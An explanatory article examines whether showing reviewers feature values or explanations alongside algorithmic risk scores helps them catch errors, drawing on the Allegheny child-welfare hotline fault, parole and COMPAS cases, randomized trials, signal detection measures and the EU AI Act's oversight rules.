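# Do Score Explanations and Feature Displays Help Human Reviewers Catch Errors?

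## Scores, explanations, and the errors a reviewer can make

Banks, hospitals and public agencies make many of their decisions in two steps. An algorithm turns the data on a case into a score, which may be a number, such as a risk from 1 to 20, or a label, such as "overpriced". A person, the reviewer, then sees the score and makes or approves the decision. A decision that departs from the score's recommendation is an override. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list error detection among the aims of such oversight. They add that it works only if the error is detectable, the overseer can spot it, and there is an effective way to intervene.

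Many systems show the reviewer a score along with the values that went into it, or an explanation of why it was high or low, in the hope that the reviewer will notice errors in how it was produced. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Some argue that the added information helps, some that it mainly makes reviewers trust the score and discourages them from looking at the original data, and some that the effect depends on how much work checking takes.

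### One loan application, four displays

For example, a loan officer is reviewing an application for 12,000 euros. The case record, meaning the original data on the case, contains payslips, bank statements, a credit history and a letter from the applicant's employer. A model takes a few values from this record, such as monthly income, existing debt and missed payments, and uses them to compute a risk of default from 1 to 20. These values are the model's input features. The bank's rule is to refuse applications that score 15 or above, and this one scores 17.

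The officer could be working from any of four displays:

- The record only. There is no score to follow or to doubt, and experimenters use this display as a baseline.
- The record and the score: the file, plus the number 17.
- The record, the score and the feature values. A panel, the feature display, adds "monthly income 420, existing debt 3,000, missed payments 0".
- The record, the score and an explanation, meaning any added account of why the algorithm gave this score. A feature attribution lists the features with the amount each pushed the score up or down (income +7, missed payments −2). A narrative explanation puts the reasons in prose, which a language model now usually writes.

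Studies don't always keep these categories separate, so it helps to check what participants saw on the screen. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 121 lay people judge loan applications. Every participant saw six feature values and a recommendation, and one group also saw "feature-based explanations". These were importance scores for the model as a whole, identical for every applicant, so they didn't explain any particular recommendation. Participants also had no underlying file to check the six values against, so they couldn't have found out if one was wrong.

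A feature display and an explanation are both summaries of the record, and a summary leaves things out. The child-welfare score that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* boils hundreds of data elements down to one number. An explanation comes later still in the chain, because software computes it from the features and the score. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a small theorem. Write R for the best average result that an ideal reader could reach with given information. Then

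R(case data, prediction, explanation) = R(case data, prediction).

The explanation is what statisticians call a garbling, meaning that it carries no information beyond what was already in its inputs. Expecting it to help therefore means assuming that people don't get everything out of the data by themselves. That is a reasonable assumption about an officer with ten minutes to read sixty pages of statements. But a reviewer who reads the explanation instead of the file loses useful information. In a worked example with patient data and chest X-rays, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated that an ideal reader could gain substantially less from the explanation alone than from the full data, for all four kinds of explanation they tried.

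### Four ways a score can mislead

Suppose the payslip shows 4,200 euros a month and somebody typed 420. The model has worked as designed, and 17 is a sensible score for a person with that income. An officer can catch this error most easily with the feature display, by comparing the 420 on the screen with the 4,200 in the file. An attribution that prints the input values would work as well. With only the score, the officer can see that a healthy file has been rated high risk, but not why. A narrative explanation may even hide the error, since "income is low relative to the repayments" sounds plausible. Input errors like this have occurred at the child-welfare hotline, where database queries returned zeros for counts that were not zero.

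Now suppose every value is correct, but the applicant is a fisherman who earns a year's money in four months. A model that learned mostly from salaried borrowers may treat eight months without income as a sign of distress. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical version, in which a usually reliable system meets a case unlike those it learned from and still predicts a low risk of malignancy with full confidence. The fisherman's record shows the unusual income pattern, but an attribution can help more than a plain list of values. It shows that the months without income drove the score, and the officer knows why they are harmless. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a starker example, in which a lung cancer model's explanation for its diagnosis highlights an artefact outside the lung. But neither an attribution nor a list of values necessarily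 shows that the model has seen few similar cases.

The model has no feature for some relevant facts. For example, the employer's letter may mention that the job ends next month. The score will then probably be too low, and the officer can correct it only by using the record. An explanation computed from the features cannot contain the missing fact. The feature display can help indirectly, if the officer reads the list and notices that it has no line for an upcoming job loss.

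Sometimes no reviewer could have known that a recommendation was wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with exactly the same inputs and the same recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. No display could help a reviewer tell them apart. De-Arteaga and colleagues tie this problem to the kind of task. A diagnostic question, such as whether a head scan shows a bleed, has an answer that a person could in principle find out today. A prognostic question is about the future, and some of its uncertainty cannot be removed.

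The last case makes many measurements unreliable. If a researcher marks a score as wrong because the borrower later defaulted, some of the "wrong" scores will be ones that no one could have caught, and a reviewer who accepts them is not being foolish. Fok and Weld call reliance judged this way outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, which judges reliance by whether the algorithm could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. This standard is fairer, but it requires estimating how well the person and the algorithm would each do, which is much harder than collecting outcomes.

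### Names for the reviewer's mistakes

Automation bias is following a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, who call it "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The term covers two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem, or failing to act on it, because the system did not flag it. For example, an officer sees a score of 4, doesn't open the bank statements, and so misses the gambling debts. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, an officer refuses because the score is 17, even though the file contains a payslip for 4,200 euros.

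Experiments have found both kinds of error. The 2017 paper *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared people who wrote prescriptions with and without software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to raise an alert, participants made 28.7% more omission errors than the group without alerts. They also acted on false alerts.

Overreliance is accepting the algorithm's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, whatever the reason. An officer who reads the whole file carefully but misjudges it can therefore count as overrelying without any automation bias. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If the officer would have refused the loan anyway, we can't learn anything about reliance from her accepting a score of 17. They therefore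 define reliance only over cases where the person and the algorithm initially disagree. To find those cases, an experimenter has to collect a first decision before showing the score, as 20 of the 22 experimental papers reviewed in Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, did. This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic if reviewers normally receive the score and the file together.

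### Counting caught errors

Researchers have often measured something other than whether a display helps people catch wrong scores. Of the 22 papers in that review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 8 reported the share of decisions that agreed with the algorithm, and several reported how much people said they trusted it.

Agreement rises whether people accept more correct scores or more wrong ones. Stated trust can also differ from behavior, since people may override scores they say they trust or follow scores they say they distrust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline worker may think a risk score is quite reliable and still override it, because risk is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate. Confidence is no better a measure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone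 and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

Accuracy also fails as a measure, although it seems like the safe choice. For example, say a reviewer sees 100 scores, 20 of which are wrong. The decisions are yes or no, so overriding a wrong score always gives the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
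| Wrong scores overridden (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Right scores overridden (of 80) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Decisions that agree with the score | 82 | 90 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Criterion c | 0.64 | 1.08 |

Without explanations, the reviewer catches 10 wrong scores and accepts 72 correct ones, compared with 6 and 76 with explanations. Accuracy doesn't reveal that four more wrong scores go through, because four fewer needless overrides keep the total at 82 cases right.

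The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well an observer can tell two things apart from how ready the observer is to say "yes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for exactly this job. Imagine that each case leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt about the score. Wrong scores tend to leave more doubt than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer overrides when doubt passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

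d′ = z(share of wrong scores overridden) − z(share of right scores overridden).

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Without explanations, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. With explanations, it is −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. The criterion, c, marks the threshold for overriding and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A higher c means reviewers are less willing to override.

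In the example, most of the fall in errors caught comes from the change in threshold. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.28 while needless overrides fell from 8 to 4, the reviewer would have caught about 7 of the 20 wrong scores. The drop in d′ accounts for roughly one more missed error. A real study of this size could not establish that drop, because with 20 wrong scores each d′ has a standard error of about 0.35. With small counts, a reviewer may also catch every error or none, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which is to add half a case to the number caught and one to the total.

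Whether a higher threshold is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, even though missing a brain bleed is worse than taking an unneeded second look at a scan. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds that a score is right by the ratio of what is at stake when the score is right to what is at stake when it is wrong. With 80 right scores to 20 wrong and equal stakes, the threshold is 4, so the reviewer should override only on evidence at least four times as likely to appear with a wrong score as with a right one. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a needless override, the threshold is 0.4, and the reviewer should override even on rather weak evidence.

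The pattern also appears in real data. In the loan pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, accuracy was about 66% in every group. People who saw only the feature values and the recommendation overrode 38% of the wrong recommendations, while people who also saw the predicted profit or loss of each choice overrode 29%. With 121 participants, that difference could be chance (p = 0.14). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, newer experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the photographs, specifications and asking price, plus an AI label that was right 75% of the time. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw separate labels based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for every label. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but overrides of wrong labels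 fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and overrides of right labels from 32.2% to 22.6%. Those rates put d′ at about 0.31 and 0.38, both very low, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Accuracy improved mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that is usually right.

Papers define the signal differently, so d′ does not always measure the same thing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a theme was present. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with no AI help, an AI recommendation, or a recommendation plus explanation, but both kinds of help made people readier to say yes. The signal was the theme rather than an AI error, so the result shows a change in how much evidence people required, but not how many AI errors they caught. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit. Applying that coding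 to the 100 scores leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

All of these measures also require knowing which scores were wrong. An experimenter can choose cases with known answers, but in a working office usually nobody can tell. The false zeros at the child-welfare hotline are a useful exception because De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score each worker saw with the score the model should have shown.

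## The Allegheny hotline fault and the question it left open

The false zeros appeared at a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The worker who takes a call decides whether to screen the case in for investigation or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score, but a software fault made many of the scores wrong. Creating this situation as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant giving false information to people who decide about endangered children. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the accident to study whether workers would override the distorted scores.

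### How the score worked and how it failed

The score comes from two models trained on the county's referrals from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other the chance that someone will call about the child again. Software converts each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with each rank covering 5% of cases. The worker sees only the highest rank that either model gives any child in the family, so for a family with three children, the worker sees one of six ranks.

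If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a worker can still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, says its call screeners always keep discretion over how to use the score.

For each case, workers had the caller's account, the county's database, the score and, where it applied, the label. They saw no feature display or explanation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the worker talks to the caller, can look the family up, and enters the details of the referral before receiving the score. Handling a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, so most workers probably had an opinion before they saw the score.

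Because of the false zeros, the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Workers could still look up the correct figures in the database. Some mismatches arose only because information about a case changes as it develops. For example, the person first named as the perpetrator may turn out to be the wrong one.

The "correct" score is the one the model would have produced from the right inputs, though even that score can be wrong about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded cases that the law required the county to investigate and cases already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals where the worker had seen a score and had a real choice.

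In a later version of the study, published in 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues analyze a slightly smaller sample of 10,946 referrals. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in only 22%. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. By their count, the label was missing from 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, and only 41 referrals had it when they should not have.

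### What the workers did with wrong scores

Workers treated cases with similar displayed scores differently depending on whether the score was too low, so they were not simply following it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those where the score was too low and about 30% of the others. Even at the lowest displayed scores, they screened in around 30% of cases. They also investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, and so avoided many omission errors.

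The investigations mostly supported the workers' judgment. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigations with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

It is much less clear that workers corrected scores that were too high. Below the top band of scores, they treated overestimated cases about the same as correctly scored ones. In the top band they did somewhat better, screening in 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. But only about 41 referrals were wrongly labelled, so chance alone could move the 57% by some 15 points either way.

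The later version also makes a less flattering comparison, between wrongly labelled cases and unlabelled cases that had the same correct score. Workers appeared more likely to screen in the wrongly labelled cases (p = 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold De-Arteaga and colleagues had chosen), and the resulting investigations appeared less likely to end in services. This is compatible with the result from comparing wrongly and rightly labelled cases, because workers may have resisted a false label more than a true one and still have been influenced by it, which would mean some commission errors.

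Cheng and Chouldechova suggest two possible reasons why people correct low scores but let high ones stand. Overestimates may be harder to spot, or staff may care more about not missing abuse than about avoiding a needless investigation. The procedure also favors letting high scores stand, since staff need a supervisor's approval to screen out a labelled case but not to screen it in.

### Whether anyone caught the fault

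Workers made sensible decisions on many of the affected cases without knowing that anything was wrong with the inputs, so this was not a case of people checking a computer's work and finding its mistakes. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the county fixed the fault in February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch.

The workers may not have been checking the score against the file at all. A worker who never opened the database and paid little attention to the score, but listened carefully to the caller, would also screen in more of the underestimated cases. Families whose risk the score understates are, on average, riskier than other families with the same displayed score, and calls about riskier families probably sound worse. In the data, this worker would look the same as one who had compared the score with the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information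 could have come from the call or from the database. Their result is strong evidence that workers didn't blindly follow the score, but much weaker evidence that they verified it.

A second difficulty is that the fault was not random. A false zero can only replace a value that was not zero, so families with long histories had the most values that could be wrongly set to zero, and those are often the families a worker would worry about anyway. In the later version, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from the features of a case how far off its score would be, though neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Among cases with the same correct score, they found that the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low as when it had been right. If workers had only been correcting for the error, they would have treated the two groups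 the same. The likely explanation is that the families with scores that were too low were in more trouble than even the correct score indicated. Once investigated, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high.

Cheng and Chouldechova tried to adjust for some of these differences, using 14,475 referrals from the same county and the same fault. At a given displayed score, workers were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in an underestimated case than a correctly scored one. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor cut the gap to 16 points, and adjusting for the allegations, the ages and number of people involved, and similar details cut it to 12. So workers were responding to something beyond the displayed score and the recorded features of the referral. It might have been a database entry or the tone of the caller's voice, but the data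 can't distinguish between the two.

### The researchers' reasons

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and offered two reasons why the workers did well. First, the model received a zero, but workers could still see the right number in the case record and had time to look at it. Second, many of them had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw data on their own. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would do as well.

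Cheng and Chouldechova looked into this by sorting the county's 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, 16 juniors, who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. Juniors followed the score more closely than seniors. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. Across the whole scale, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than seniors did, so time on the job alone doesn't explain the difference.

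But juniors were no worse at compensating for the fault. For cases without the mandatory label, an underestimated score went with a rise in screen-ins of 14 points among seniors, 15 among juniors and 14 among temporary staff. This weakens the second reason, at least in its simple form. If learning the job without a score protected workers, juniors should have screened out more of the underestimated cases. However, they may have picked up good habits from senior colleagues. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes give the more complex cases to experienced staff, which makes the groups harder to compare.

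None of this affects the first reason, because everyone had the database. Everyone also heard the call before seeing the score, which could explain the result equally well.

### Two opposite predictions

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the tool gave workers a score but did not explain its predictions or display any of the feature values. They make two guesses about what would have happened if it had.

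The first is that workers might have discovered the fault. Suppose a teacher calls about a boy, and the worker finds four earlier referrals in the database, but a feature display beside the score shows "previous referrals: 0". The worker would have a specific contradiction to report. A score of 9 alone would only have seemed a bit low.

The second possibility is that workers would have trusted the display. A list of the family's history looks like the result of a completed search, so a worker with other calls waiting might read "previous referrals: 0", conclude that this is a first report, and never open the database. The researchers feared that such a summary would have discouraged workers from examining the original data and so led to more omission errors. In the later version, De-Arteaga and colleagues repeat both possibilities and describe the second as overreliance that explanations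 might have induced.

The Allegheny data don't show which of these predictions is right. No worker saw a feature display or an explanation, so there is no comparison group. The study shows only that reviewers in one office did fairly well without explanations, not that reviewers do better without them. The fault's long life also doesn't prove that a display would have exposed it.

Both predictions could also be right. One worker who notices the false zero and reports it can get the software fixed for everybody, while each worker who trusts the zero may mishandle only the case at hand. A display could therefore make decisions worse for a few weeks and still get the fault fixed two years sooner. A study that counts only errors per case would not measure that benefit.

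One detail from the county's history gives the first prediction a little support. For the first four months, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the tool displayed a risk score of 0 for newborns, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The county had fixed that by the end of November 2016. The false zeros among the inputs lasted until 2019. Workers couldn't see them on the score screen, and the scores they produced looked ordinary. Two bugs are too few to test the prediction, and an impossible value can be discovered in many ways. Laboratory studies of neglected raw data and of visible but strange inputs test the two predictions more directly.

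### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Transcripts can show what workers thought about a score, which records of their decisions can't. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The recordings cover 207 referrals and date from soon after the county introduced a similar 1-to-20 score. The county randomly gave some teams access to the score. Those teams saw a dial with the number and a chart of how often children at each score were later placed outside the home. Like the Allegheny workers, they saw no feature values and no explanation.

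The teams read the family's history and then the new report, discussed the case, and only then opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a team then changed its mind, both times from screening out to taking action, after seeing scores of 16 and 20. They also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

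Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view. When the two differed, caseworkers usually kept their decision and came up with a reason why the score was off, such as that it put too much weight on old history or couldn't reflect a recent divorce. They explained one inflated score as "probably because of the alcohol". With no explanation on the screen, people supplied their own, and some of these were mistaken. For instance, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to push the score up. The model did not use criminal records, and a feature display would have corrected their mistake.

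This habit may also explain why a fault like Allegheny's can go unnoticed for so long. One Douglas County team saw a score of 1, lower than they had expected, and attributed it to the family having little history. That was a reasonable guess, but a false zero produces a low score that looks the same. A worker who sees only the number therefore has a harmless explanation and no reason to suspect the software.

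Which of the two predictions applies probably depends on whether the team reads the family's history before looking at the panel. A team that has just read out four earlier referrals would probably notice if the panel listed none, but a team that starts with the panel has nothing to compare it with and may decide it doesn't need to read the history. Neither county tested whether the order matters, which is a more specific question than whether displays help.

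### Trials of the score itself

At least three randomized trials have tested whether giving child-protection staff a score improves decisions, including the one that produced the Douglas County recordings. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, note that pandemic disruption and the method of randomization left the Douglas County trial too weak to detect effects on what later happened to the children. Their own trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after hearing the allegation read aloud. For the rest, the same screen showed no score. The team had the usual records for both groups. Workers knew what kinds of inputs the model used and could look up nearly all of them, but received no explanation of why a particular score was high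 or low.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the gains did not come from simply following the scores. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams got better at identifying children in danger by combining the score with information the model did not use, above all the new allegation.

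Grimon and Mills looked for the mechanism in the notes that teams took during their discussions. When a score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills interpret this as a shift of attention. The score summarized the family's past, which may have let teams think about what had changed instead of searching old records. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

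Something similar may have happened in Allegheny. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, screen-ins rose from 65% before the tool to 77% after it, even though most of them never displayed the label. Many still had fairly high scores, which accounts for part of the rise. The researchers also suggest that the tool led workers to pay more attention in general to the history in the database.

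This evidence is mixed for the second prediction. The score seems to have left people thinking harder about the case, so a score doesn't have to make them lazy. However, the proposed benefit depends on letting the score replace some of the digging. That works well when the inputs are right, but if they are false zeros, people may skip the digging that would have caught the problem. Grimon and Mills measured the effect of a working tool, so their trial can't show how much harm comes from relying on the score in this way when the tool breaks.

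A third trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Unlike most of the Douglas County teams, these supervisors responded to high scores, so a wrong high score would presumably have influenced them more. But this trial also compared having a score with having none, so it doesn't show what an explanation would add.

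### An explanation display for screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe building the kind of display that Allegheny lacked. They worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a 1-to-20 score based on 461 features. They watched the teams at work and ran a simulated session in which three teams reviewed real past referrals with the score but no explanation. They then designed five displays to go with the score and tested them with 12 people from outside the field and 13 of the screeners.

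The screeners' feedback favoured a feature attribution, which fits the way they already worked. Zytek and colleagues had seen teams in ordinary meetings spend much of their five to ten minutes per case weighing risk factors against protective ones, and the attribution arranges the model's inputs in much the same way. It might also spare workers who disagree with a score from having to guess which factors lay behind it, a problem that the Douglas County transcripts illustrate.

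But a display that people find useful may not help them catch errors. An attribution in a familiar form could make a false zero easy to spot, or it could make the team feel that it had already weighed the factors. Zytek and colleagues mention cognitive biases that explanations can cause, and they left the effect on decisions to future work. Their simulated session comes close to the experiment that Allegheny could not run. Without putting any child at risk, researchers could give teams old referrals, replace a few of the model's inputs with zeros, show some teams the attribution and others only the score, and record who opens the file.

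## The case that showing inputs and explanations helps reviewers catch errors

One prediction about Allegheny was that a worker who saw "previous referrals: 0" on the screen would have recognized the error and reported it. The broader argument for disclosure is that reviewers can't trace a wrong score to bad data they can't see. A loan officer who sees only a score of 17 may feel that it is too high, but she can't trace it to an income of 420 euros if the screen doesn't show income. A list of inputs also shows her what the model doesn't use. If the employer's letter isn't listed, she knows that the score doesn't reflect it and can adjust for it herself. An explanation also gives her a specific claim to check. She can dispute "high risk because of eight months without income" if she knows that the applicant fishes for a living and has a seasonal income.

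### A wrong answer on a parole form

In July 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison since he was sixteen for his part in a robbery that left a man dead. He hadn't had a disciplinary infraction in ten years. The board cited his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". COMPAS is a commercial tool that computes risk scores from a long questionnaire, and its maker treats the weights as a trade secret. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer Rodríguez wrote to from prison, tells the story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

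The New York version of COMPAS used two inputs on prison conduct, the official disciplinary record and the answer to question 19, which asked the staff member filling in the form whether the prisoner appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". On Rodríguez's form, the staff member had ticked yes. A reader who saw both inputs could have noticed that they conflicted. But the board relied on the score, and according to Washington Monthly, neither the board nor Rodríguez knew how the software had calculated it.

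Rodríguez found the wrong answer on his own form, and then he had to show that it mattered. He compared forms with other prisoners and found a man whose answers matched his except on question 19. When staff reassessed another prisoner who also had a yes on that question and changed only that answer to no, his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. In September the staff member agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change too, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time it released him.

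The case is good evidence that people need to see an input to find out that it is wrong, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers. The man who found this error had his freedom at stake and months to study a single form, and even he noticed it only after the board had turned him down. The board that finally released him did so after talking to him, with the wrong score still in the file, so its decision to override the score didn't depend on a better display.

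### Opening up the whole model

Citing cases like this one, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her coauthors argue that defendants need more than access to the inputs. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) says that "data input transparency alone is insufficient to help wronged defendants", because a defendant also has to show how the error affected the score. The paper says Rodríguez couldn't do this, but Washington Monthly reports that he could, thanks to the other prisoner's reassessment. With the formula, he could have calculated the effect in a minute, without relying on a chance discovery in someone else's file.

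In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes using models simple enough for a person to work through by hand. One example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. If a judge notices that the form lists five prior offenses for a 30-year-old man but his file contains only two, she can redo the prediction herself, and it changes from arrest to no arrest.

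A short rule also leaves less room for typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of the answers wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%.

For the three inputs in the simple rule, it is about 3%. The 1% is Rudin's illustration, not a measured rate, and many of the mistakes on a long form would presumably barely affect the score.

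Rudin and colleagues also had trouble checking scores without seeing the inputs or the formula. In the Broward County records, they found people with long criminal histories and a COMPAS score of 1, the lowest possible. The scores looked wrong, but the researchers couldn't tell whether somebody had entered the history incorrectly or the formula gave it little weight. An Allegheny worker looking at a strangely low score had much the same problem.

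COMPAS is also a good example of why reviewers need to know what a score leaves out. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects many of them don't know this. A judge who believes the score already includes it won't count it at all. With a transparent model, she could see that it was missing.

Showing reviewers a score's inputs and explanations helps only if they can act on what they learn. In April 2025, ProPublica reported on a Louisiana law that replaces much of the parole board's discretion with a risk score. The score does not account for prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves. Telling board members about this omission would not restore their power to correct for it.

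Rudin is much less keen on the explanations that most software offers, which a second program computes for a model too complex or too secret to read. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a reviewer can't tell which 10% to distrust. So one of the strongest advocates of disclosure would reject many of the displays that other advocates want to build. She does concede that even this kind of explanation would have revealed that one X-ray model had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on some of the images.

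A simple, open model isn't enough by itself either. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which the scoring system was very simple, but someone entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. He went free before trial and, by their account, killed a bystander. Anyone comparing the form with the file could have caught the mistake, but apparently nobody did.

### The same idea in the EU AI Act

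Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act impose legal duties that reflect the case for disclosure. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The idea is that people who understand an output can reject it. Neither article prescribes a particular display, so a bank must still decide whether to show its loan officers feature values, an attribution or something else.

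These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted amendments that postponed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as mostly a way of buying time. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The human oversight duties themselves stay the same.

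### Radiologists who could read the reasoning

Experiments can measure how often an explanation helps a reviewer, which court cases and statutes can't. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable recent experiment, run with 101 American radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They typed in their diagnoses instead of picking from a list.

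A control group of 24 saw only the case. The others also saw one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old by the time of the study. The standard output gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third gave one diagnosis and a step-by-step account of how the model had arrived at it.

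| Shown with the case | Radiologists | Model's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

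Only the step-by-step format was clearly better than having no AI. It was also 7.2 points better than the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors in LLM predictions".

Their own figures make this hard to accept. The radiologists who saw the steps were also getting better advice, because asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. Here it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Even if both groups had treated right and wrong advice the same way, that extra case could have added up to 5 points. It may account for much of the 7.2 points, but not all of them.

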